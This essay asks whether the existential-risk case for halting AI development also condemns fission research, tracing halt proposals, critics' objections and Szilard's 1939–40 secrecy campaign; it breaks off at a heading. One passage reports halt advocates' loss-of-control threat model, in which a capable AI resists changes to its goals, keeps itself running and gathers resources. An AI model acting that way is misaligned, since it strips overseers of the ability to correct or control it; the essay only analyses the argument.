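# Does the existential-risk argument for halting AI also condemn nuclear physics and the internet?

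## The argument for a halt and the objection to it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A growing number of researchers and campaigners hold that advanced artificial intelligence poses such a risk, and that governments or courts should therefore halt its development, temporarily or permanently. Critics usually respond with the parallel-technology objection, which is that people could have said the same of nuclear physics, the internet, and nearly any other powerful technology, and that we are right to have those technologies. The strength of this objection depends partly on what advocates of a halt want to stop and partly on how they argue for stopping it, and they disagree with one another about both.

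### What present proposals would stop

The shortest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has drawn more than 71,000 signatures since the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released it on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The signatories want to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it (quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The statement includes no technical threshold or means of enforcement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted it as prohibiting any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, which would still allow much ordinary AI work.

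Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, drafted a detailed treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Nobody in the coalition could train a new model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), and training with more than 10^22 would require approval and monitoring. States would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into supervised facilities and restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods. People could keep using existing AI, and narrow systems for uses such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation could continue.

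The halt would cover a large part of the field, but not all of it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had by 2025 trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 operations, starting with GPT-4, so the treaty's ban begins at less than a tenth of GPT-4's scale. Scher and colleagues set the line low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same computation every year.

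A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 would bind fewer people. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. According to EconoTimes's *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to bar these developers from building or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had on the day of filing. A separate order would bar them from letting AI systems run research towards more capable systems on their own. Some states have asked for less. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a Florida motion to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and suits by eight states to stop the company from developing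 self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards in place.

### The argument in steps

Advocates seldom set their reasoning out as a list. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Developing advanced AI could cause human extinction.
2. The chance of this is not negligible.
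3. No ordinary benefit, such as new medicines or faster growth, would make up for the loss.
4. If a technology could cause extinction, the chance is not negligible and no ordinary benefit would make up for the loss, then people should stop developing it until someone has shown it to be safe.
5. So people should stop developing advanced AI until someone has shown it to be safe.

The fourth step is a rule about technologies in general, and the conclusion does not follow without it. The objection is based on this step, because anyone can apply the rule to a technology other than AI.

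The argument also depends heavily on what "not negligible" means. It can mean only that nobody can rule extinction out. The possibility version of the argument reads it this way and holds that people must halt a technology whenever they cannot rule out that it will cause extinction. The likelihood version sets a stricter test, under which people must halt a technology if it is substantially likely to cause extinction, by a mechanism that someone has stated, with no second try after a failure.

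The premise about benefits does not establish the possibility version on its own, though it makes it easy to slide from one version to the other. Let p be the chance of extinction if development goes ahead, L the size of that loss, and B the benefit if all goes well. Leaving aside any dangers that a halt would itself bring, halting is the better bet when pL is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p is greater than B/(B + L). The premise that no ordinary benefit makes up for the loss implies only that L is larger than B, so the threshold is below one half, but it could be 40 per cent or one in a billion. The possibility version also requires L to be so much larger than B that the threshold is practically zero. Some people believe this about extinction, but it is a much stronger claim than the premise.

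The leading advocates hold the likelihood version of the argument in their own texts. MIRI's summary of the treaty begins by stating that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told Canadian legislators that loss of control is the default outcome of the present race and human extinction its likely result (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025, official transcript).

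Proponents of a halt also describe how people could lose control of AI. An automated training process sets the billions of numerical weights in a modern AI system. Engineers do not write the system's behaviour line by line, and nobody can directly give it a chosen goal. Yet a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and resist changes to that goal, since all of these would help it achieve the goal. If it outperforms people at every mental task and its goals differ from theirs, they may lose control of it permanently. Scher and colleagues add that the hardest problems in aligning AI with human intentions are likely to appear only in systems so powerful that humanity could not recover from a failure.

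The same researchers offer another argument for readers who find this too pessimistic. They write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more once AI outperforms humans at every task. They argue that accepting such odds would be wholly inconsistent with practice in the nuclear industry, where people take stringent measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison supports strict safety measures but does not by itself support a halt, since regulators license reactors rather than forbid them. The case for a halt also requires the claim that no lesser measure would work. Scher and colleagues make that claim, arguing that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence. They grant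 that bans are usually the wrong tool for dangerous technologies, but call superintelligence "uniquely dangerous".

The plaintiffs in San Francisco rely on the defendants' own estimates of the risk. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, up to the death of everyone on Earth. It cites the estimate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is a chance of about 25 per cent that AI's future goes "really, really badly". This is an argument from likelihood, although Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction, and the figure for extinction alone would have to be lower. The Statement on Superintelligence is harder to classify, because a person could sign it on either version of the argument. Its preamble lists "even potential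 human extinction" among its concerns without giving odds, and its first condition puts the burden of proof on those who want to build.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much if, were it sound, it would also establish something plainly false. Suppose a father forbids his daughter to cycle to school because people sometimes die cycling. She points out that people also sometimes die walking and in cars, so by his reasoning she could never go to school. She has shown that some step in his reasoning is mistaken, though not which one, and he needs a better argument if he still wants to forbid cycling. She has not shown that cycling is safe.

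The parallel-technology objection works in the same way, with an earlier technology in place of the walk to school. To make it succeed, the objector has to show three things:

- The premises also fit the earlier technology, going by what people knew when they were developing it.
- Halting that technology would have been wrong.
- No relevant difference remains between that technology and AI.

An advocate of a halt can resist at any of these points, so there are three possible replies. The father might deny that the comparison fits, because nobody has ever died on the footpath to this school. He might accept the unwelcome result and say that he should not be driving her on that road either. Or he might narrow the rule, explaining that he is worried about one junction where lorries have killed two cyclists this year.

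Denying that the argument applies to earlier technologies does little to defend the version based on the mere possibility of extinction. Nobody could have proved in 1450 that printing would not, through some long chain of discoveries and wars, lead to the destruction of mankind, and the same is true of radio and the steam engine. If being unable to rule out extinction is enough to justify a halt, it would justify halting nearly every technology, and the objection is close to decisive. The objection is much harder to make against the version based on the likelihood of extinction. The objector must show that somebody at the time had serious grounds for thinking extinction probable and could explain how it would happen. Nobody did for the printing press, but whether anybody did for some work in nuclear physics is a real question that only the historical record can answer.

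How hard it is to accept the unwelcome result depends on the technology. Plenty of people would say the world should have slowed or stopped the development of nuclear weapons, but few would say so of printing. Neither side can rely on how a technology turned out, however, because a good outcome does not show that people were right to take the risk. So when the objector says that a halt "would have been wrong", this has to mean wrong given the information available at the time, which is harder to establish than that we are now glad to have the technology.

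The most natural reply is to tighten the rule, as in the move from the possibility version to the likelihood version, but this reply also invites the most suspicion. A tighter rule is respectable if the added condition is relevant to the danger and if someone could apply it to a new technology without knowing in advance which verdict they want. If an advocate adds conditions only until AI is the only technology the rule still covers, the objector may fairly complain that the advocate chose the premises to fit the conclusion.

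The best-known advocates of a halt, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, do not condemn technology in general. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that humanity regulates technology far too much in many cases. They think that American regulators kill more people by delaying drugs than they save, and that onerous rules essentially destroyed the country's nuclear power industry. They would let people keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars. Because they concede that much of the caution about earlier technologies was a mistake, they need to explain why caution about superintelligence is not also a mistake.

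### The objection in its holders' words

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending that year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, made a version of the objection that many people have repeated since. Critics had asked who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models on an unsuspecting world. Aaronson replied that one could equally ask what right earlier entrepreneurs had to introduce the printing press, cars, electricity, the internet and radio, with all the upheaval that followed. He also recalled the opponents of nuclear power, whose certainty he now considers a disaster for the climate.

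Aaronson's list is a good reply to the complaint about consent, since nobody voted on the printing press. But upheaval is different from extinction, and he did not offer the list as an answer to people who expect extinction. If you believe AI is likely to wipe out humanity, he wrote in the same essay, "nothing else is relevant". He also described his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said it might be as high as 0.02. That is stricter than the 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, so the two sides are not far apart on how much risk is too much. One reader disputed the probability rather than the analogy, replying beneath the essay that the chance of doom could not reasonably be below 0.3 and that Aaronson was therefore inconsistent.

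Aaronson also proposed a test for when fear should prevail over curiosity. ChatGPT had a hundred million users and, as far as he knew, had killed no one, so he suggested letting curiosity win until the harm reached some tiny fraction of what we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. This is sensible for cars and toasters, because the first accidents leave plenty of people alive to learn from them, but it gives no protection against a danger whose first full occurrence would leave no one to learn from it. An advocate of the likelihood version would say that this is the kind of danger at issue.

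Aaronson returned to the subject a month later, when more than a thousand people signed an open letter for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked the signatories whether their rationale would "have applied to basically any nascent technology", and when, if ever, they would know it was safe to resume. He said he would be less confused if those who also belittled the technology openly argued that Europe should have paused the printing press to avert its wars of religion, or radio transmitters to prevent the rise of Hitler. He meant these examples as consequences of the argument that nobody would want to accept.

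Yet Aaronson thought that Yudkowsky's camp could answer his objection. In their view, AI differs from every earlier technology because "it could become to us as we are to orangutans", and it will be safe to continue once people understand their AIs well enough to explain mathematically why the AIs will do no harm. Aaronson found this position consistent but did not share it, because he saw "a few too many gaps" in the causal story from a training run to everyone's death. His doubt is about whether the premises are true of AI, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with other technologies.

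SE Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, disputes the claim that AI is different, holding that it is "roughly a normal science like physics or biology", dangerous in the same way and perhaps more so, and that society should manage it with similar means, such as safety evaluations and criteria for release. Gyges concedes that physical controls work less well for AI, which has no real equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples. The sharper charge is that the case for a halt never rested on evidence. Its advocates once feared that a program in somebody's basement might improve itself explosively, and that machines could not grasp what people want. Modern AI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and language models grasp human wishes rather well, but the advocates' conclusion has not changed, from which Gyges infers that "the goalposts will always move".

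The charge has some force against anyone who says only that "AI is different". It has less force against the stated mechanism, because people can check whether developers can give a system the goals they intend and whether capable systems resist correction. An unchanged conclusion does not prove bad faith either, since new evidence may remove one route to disaster and leave another open. For example, a machine that understands what people want may still pursue other goals. But Gyges is right that advocates should be able to say which observations would count against the danger.

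### A question in the Canadian House of Commons

The dispute came up briefly on 26 November 2025, at the hearing where Bourgon testified. Mr. Hardy, a member of the committee, asked what was so different this time. He recalled that scientists had once said a person travelling by car at 100 kilometres an hour would die, and that in the 2000s many people expected the internet to end work. Antoine Guilmain, a data protection lawyer, answered first. He said he could not define superintelligence, and he questioned whether legislators should put a moratorium on something they could not define when they had existing systems to deal with.

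Neither of Hardy's examples involves the end of humanity, so they do not show that the argument for a halt proves too much. They do support a related objection, that people who raise alarms about new technology are often wrong, which is a reason to discount the next alarm. Bourgon accepted this in part. According to the transcript, he told the committee that many of those who gave warnings had been wrong, but that others had occasionally been right: "It turned out that nuclear weapons were real." He added that we treat nuclear weapons very differently from the internet, and that general-purpose AI that does the kind of thinking people do is "different in kind" from earlier technologies because it could automate the process of automation itself.

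The contrast between weapons and the internet shows that one can restrict some technologies severely without restricting them all, which refutes the crudest form of the objection. It is not a precedent for a halt, because governments built the weapons before they agreed on any limits. Automating automation is a reason to expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful, but the step from power to extinction still depends on the argument about losing control. The words "it turned out" also depend on hindsight. Bourgon could distinguish nuclear weapons from the internet because he was speaking in 2025, whereas the physicists who might have stopped research on fission had to decide before anyone knew whether a weapon would work.

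## Fission research, 1933 to 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to hold back part of the field before anyone knew whether a weapon would work. Szilard, a Hungarian, fled Berlin for England in 1933, after Hitler took power. That September he read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of drawing useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), recounts that the remark annoyed Szilard so much that he went out for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

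The idea depends on the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it. Suppose a neutron could make a nucleus release energy along with two more neutrons. Those two could strike two further nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. If each reaction causes k further reactions on average, one reaction becomes kⁿ reactions after n rounds. The process dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k equals 1, as in a reactor, and grows if k is above 1. At k = 2, eighty rounds are enough to reach every atom in about half a kilogram of uranium.

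### The secret patent

Szilard knew of no element that behaved in this way. He applied for a British patent in 1934 anyway and had the government keep it secret, warning of a small but real chance of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes his 1935 proposal to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Szilard expected many people to find this premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

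The leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, suspected him of wanting money from the patent, and believed secrecy had no place in science. They were right about the physics. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that the patent relied on hypothetical particles made of several neutrons bound together, and that one of its example reactions would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. He thinks it was completely reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time. On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

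That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium breaks apart when it absorbs a neutron, a process called fission. Szilard heard about it in January and realized that the fragments would have more neutrons than they could hold, so some should escape. He quickly reinstated the patent.

### Two ideas of caution

Szilard wanted to keep any discovery of such neutrons from the Germans. In his memoir, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he thought first of the two people most likely to look for them: Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Enrico Fermi, who had just reached Columbia University from Fascist Italy. Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, took Szilard's message to Fermi and came back with the reply "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant, he said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and so could sustain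 a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi answered that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying, he would get excited.

Szilard thought this conversation showed how he and Fermi would differ from then on. Both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking every precaution. Fermi was being careful about what to believe, as physicists are when they decline to announce an effect that nobody has measured, while Szilard was being careful about what to do. A person can do both by thinking a danger improbable and still guarding against it, as long as the precautions do not require giving up too much. Fermi thought secrecy was too great a sacrifice because he regarded publication as basic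 to scientific morality.

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the exchange in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that an expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. They reject the moral that every remote possibility deserves attention if we might die of it, which is consistent with their holding the likelihood version of the argument. They also ask what physical argument Fermi could have had. According to Weart, his argument was that a splitting nucleus seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. He was wrong, but it was a fair guess before anyone had measured the number. Yudkowsky and Soares also tell the story as if the conversation followed directly from the idea of 1933, when "Nuts!" would have been a much better answer than it was after the discovery of fission. Fermi's 10 per cent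 was the chance of a chain reaction, not the chance that anyone would die.

### The attempt of spring 1939

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on the subject. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to think they were in an ordinary race to publish.

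Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons released by fission. Fermi's group found them too. The two groups estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true number is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible, since many neutrons escape or are absorbed without causing fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the results back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go along with it, saying that this was after all a democracy, and he arranged for the journal to delay printing.

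The agreement lasted only days. On 18 March Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can run. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that the plan would work but drafted a letter asking his institute to wait.

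The French refused, cabling that the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American news service had already reported similar work from Washington in February. Szilard explained that the Washington neutrons were of a different and harmless kind, which came out some seconds after fission. Joliot replied that he thought they should publish now. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it is. By then George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, had released the American papers. According to Szilard, one reason was that Rabi assumed the secret was out after meeting a physicist in Illinois who knew the results because Szilard had told him in confidence.

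The French estimate soon led George Thomson to warn the British government, and three German physicists wrote to the authorities in Berlin. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes a secret German meeting on fission on 29 April, which was immediately followed by a project in the war office. Even so, French agreement probably would not have delayed matters much. German chemists had published their discovery of fission, and Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer, on hearing the news, each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

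### Why they thought a bomb unlikely

Fermi, Bohr and the French all expected a bomb to take many years, if it ever came, and they had some good reasons. Anyone who imagined a bomb in early 1939 imagined one made of tons of natural uranium, and Weart says the French were entirely correct that no such bomb was in prospect. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and Bohr had worked out in February that slow neutrons split this isotope and not the common one, uranium-238. In *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, a letter to the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, he wrote that from then on it had been obvious to him that separated uranium-235 would make a bomb.

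Bohr doubted that the two isotopes could be separated, because they are chemically identical. SHiPS Education's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939* quotes his remark that nobody could do it without turning the United States into "one huge factory". He estimated the scale well. By Ord's figures, the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and spent some 60 per cent of its budget on separating isotopes. But Bohr misjudged what a government at war would pay for. The whole project cost as much as nine days of the country's war spending.

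The weak step was concluding that a bomb was unlikely because the designs considered so far would not work. For about a year nobody worked out how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham, and they calculated about 600 grams. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives the true figure for a bare sphere as about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times their estimate. But a bomb was conceivable if it needed kilograms rather than tons, and they sent the British government a secret memorandum instead of publishing.

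The French also had reasons for refusing the pact that had less to do with physics. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that papers circulating privately in four countries would reach Germany anyway. Their doubt about compliance was fair, given Fermi's letter. But as Ord observes, Fermi and Joliot had a conflict of interest, because they were judging whether to suppress their own hard-won discoveries. Bohr opposed secrecy on principle, believing that open science should stand above national disputes.

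### Censorship in 1940

Szilard had more success in keeping results unpublished in 1940, with Europe at war. In February he withheld his own paper on a reactor of uranium and graphite. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used in a reactor to slow neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but complied after Pegram asked him too. In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium, which turned out to offer the easiest route to a bomb.

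In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed an important paper on the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks he and his colleagues had imposed what Weart calls total censorship on American fission research, with no government participation. German troops had recently defeated the French army, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the censorship six months earlier.

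Weart thinks the carbon figure may have mattered a great deal. German physicists mismeasured graphite later in 1940, turned to heavy water instead, and never got enough of it. But according to Ord's history, Soviet physicists published the properties of graphite in the *Physical Review* that same year, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have had more readers, but it might still not have corrected the error. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who saw the names of leading physicists vanish from the journals and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb.

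The researcher Katja Grace later studied for MIRI whether Szilard had foreseen a danger and reduced it. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace found that his forecasts were good but his patent was useless, because it didn't keep the idea secret in any important way or interest the military. His other secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein calls the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because the physicists' review system grew into the government's own.

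### Running the argument on fission

Given what people knew in 1939, the premises of the argument for a halt fit fission research badly. Szilard feared that the Nazis would get terrible weapons, but nobody had serious grounds to think human extinction likely, and the worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere came later. The version of the argument that requires extinction to be likely would therefore not have stopped the research, though the version that requires only that it be possible would have.

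Szilard wanted to restrict publication, not halt research, and he wanted friendly laboratories to go ahead as fast as they could. In July 1939 he worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and in August Albert Einstein signed the letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. The government set up a committee, which promised $6,000. When little had happened by February 1940, Szilard threatened to publish his reactor paper unless the government asked him not to and took some action. He clearly wanted the United States to act first, although Grace found that the committee did not cause the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein attributes that acceleration to British scientists, who reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

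An objector can repair the comparison by applying the rule to catastrophe instead of extinction. A rule against any research with a 10 per cent chance of producing bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones would have condemned fission research in 1939. On the evidence of the time, there was a strong case against obeying it. Germany had the physicists and, from April, a secret project. A halt only in the countries willing to agree to one would have left Hitler's Germany to continue the research without rivals. According to the Nuclear Museum, Frisch and Peierls argued that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, and that the best reply was a counter-threat with a similar bomb.

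That is an argument against stopping alone, and it does not show that a halt everywhere would have been wrong. It also depended on a belief about Germany that people should have kept checking. *Are you really in a race?* describes the race as a mistake, because the Nazis decided against a programme on the American scale in 1942. Arthur Compton, who led the reactor work in Chicago, still assumed that year that the Germans were as capable as the Americans, and Wellerstein notes on Restricted Data that Compton had no access to intelligence about them. American intelligence learned only in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war, as Houghton recounts. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but the work continued after Germany's defeat.

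### Whether survival vindicates the choice

If every country had been able to stop and had done so, the losses would have been large, and people could foresee some of them. On hearing of fission, Szilard wrote that it might lead to "large-scale production of energy and radioactive elements" as well as bombs, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Reactors now generate electricity and make isotopes that doctors use in tens of millions of scans a year. Physicists would also have learned much less about the nucleus. Not all of nuclear medicine depends on fission, though. Doctors were already using X-rays and radium, and Lawrence's particle accelerators were producing medical isotopes.

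But fission research also led to the bombs that killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom puts the Cold War peak at 70,000 warheads, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. Alex Glaser (2025) reports in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the world's warhead total is rising again for the first time since the Cold War ended. Some people credit these weapons with preventing a third world war. They may be right, but the weapons also created a continuing risk of a far worse one.

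Nuclear war nearly happened several times. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American warships dropped signalling charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training exercise loaded onto American warning computers looked like a full Soviet attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, though he could not confirm it.

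The world's survival is only weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war was small. If the chance of nuclear war is q each year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since the first Soviet test is (1 − q)⁷⁷. That is about 93 per cent if q is 0.1 per cent, 46 per cent if q is 1 per cent, and 21 per cent if q is 2 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the first two values equally likely should now favour the lower one by only two to one. People can also only ever observe a history without a war that killed everyone. The objector therefore can't assume that a worldwide halt to fission research would have been wrong. The benefits of the research support that view, but whether it is right depends on how much risk the arsenals carried.

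Bostrom uses his "easy nukes" thought experiment to argue that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If Szilard had instead found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, extortionists or people who merely wanted to see what would happen could have destroyed city after city. Free research in nuclear physics would then have been a disaster, and in 1933 Szilard could not have known which of these worlds he lived in.

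By 1939 there was less luck involved than this suggests. Bohr had good reason to think that a bomb would take an industrial effort beyond any small group. People had also handled glass, metal and electricity for generations without an explosion, which counts against a bomb made from those materials, though not against a method nobody had tried. But Fermi and Joliot did not defend publication by arguing that bombs would always be hard to make, and much of the research that could have shown whether an easy method existed would also have revealed that method if there was one.

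The thought experiment doesn't show that a halt would have worked, either. In Bostrom's telling, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, dismissed physicists guess the reason and scientists abroad discover the method independently. Bostrom thinks a world with such a technology would need extraordinary policing and global governance to survive. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

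## Physics experiments feared to destroy the Earth

In 1939 nobody had serious grounds for thinking that fission research would end the human race. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, described how a single bomb test might do so. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a small group at Berkeley, and they were discussing whether a fission bomb could heat a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei release a great deal of energy if they fuse, and that energy might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and so on around the world. The hydrogen in the sea raised the same worry.

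Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. As Ord relates, Compton later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Compton badly wanted the bomb, but his reasoning was nearly the same as the modern argument for a halt. Still, stopping the American project would not have removed the danger, because a German test could have set off the same reaction. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton and Oppenheimer concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite.

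Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked the idea. He says in an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. According to Nautilus, he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who worked on it at length. But the report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, so our knowledge of how much they had shown before the test comes largely from the physicists' memories. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts in July.

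### Why the air does not burn

Unlike fission, fusion in the air would have to spread by heat. Nitrogen nuclei each carry seven positive charges, so they repel each other and fuse readily only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires extremely hot air. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. But the nuclei keep passing energy to the surrounding electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away and the reaction dies out.

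The 1946 report compared the gain and loss of energy at each temperature, and exaggerated the danger wherever data were missing. For example, its most pessimistic calculation treated every sufficiently violent collision between nitrogen nuclei as a fusion that released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic likely reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which the three physicists called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees.

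The factor of 1.6 applies at a temperature far above any that a bomb could produce in air. Wiescher and Langanke put the actual air temperature at a few million degrees. The fusion products would also escape from a small hot region before heating it, so igniting the atmosphere would require heating a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. That would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a ball that large, the electrons would also lose energy to light through a process that Compton had discovered.

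The report left open a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge did so with a purpose-built accelerator in the 1950s, without being told directly why anyone wanted the data, and found that the nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the sea would require twenty times as much deuterium as it contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever exploded.

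Bethe was right, but Ord objects to how the physicists reached their answer. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculation wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that a separate team should have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when a hydrogen bomb designed at the same laboratory yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 5 or so, because a form of lithium that the designers had thought was inert contributed much of the energy. This is good evidence that excellent physicists can overlook a reaction. But the first bomb fell short of the dangerous temperature by a factor of thousands, so an error of that size would not have ignited the air, and only a kind of reaction that nobody had thought of could have done so.

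### Three in a million

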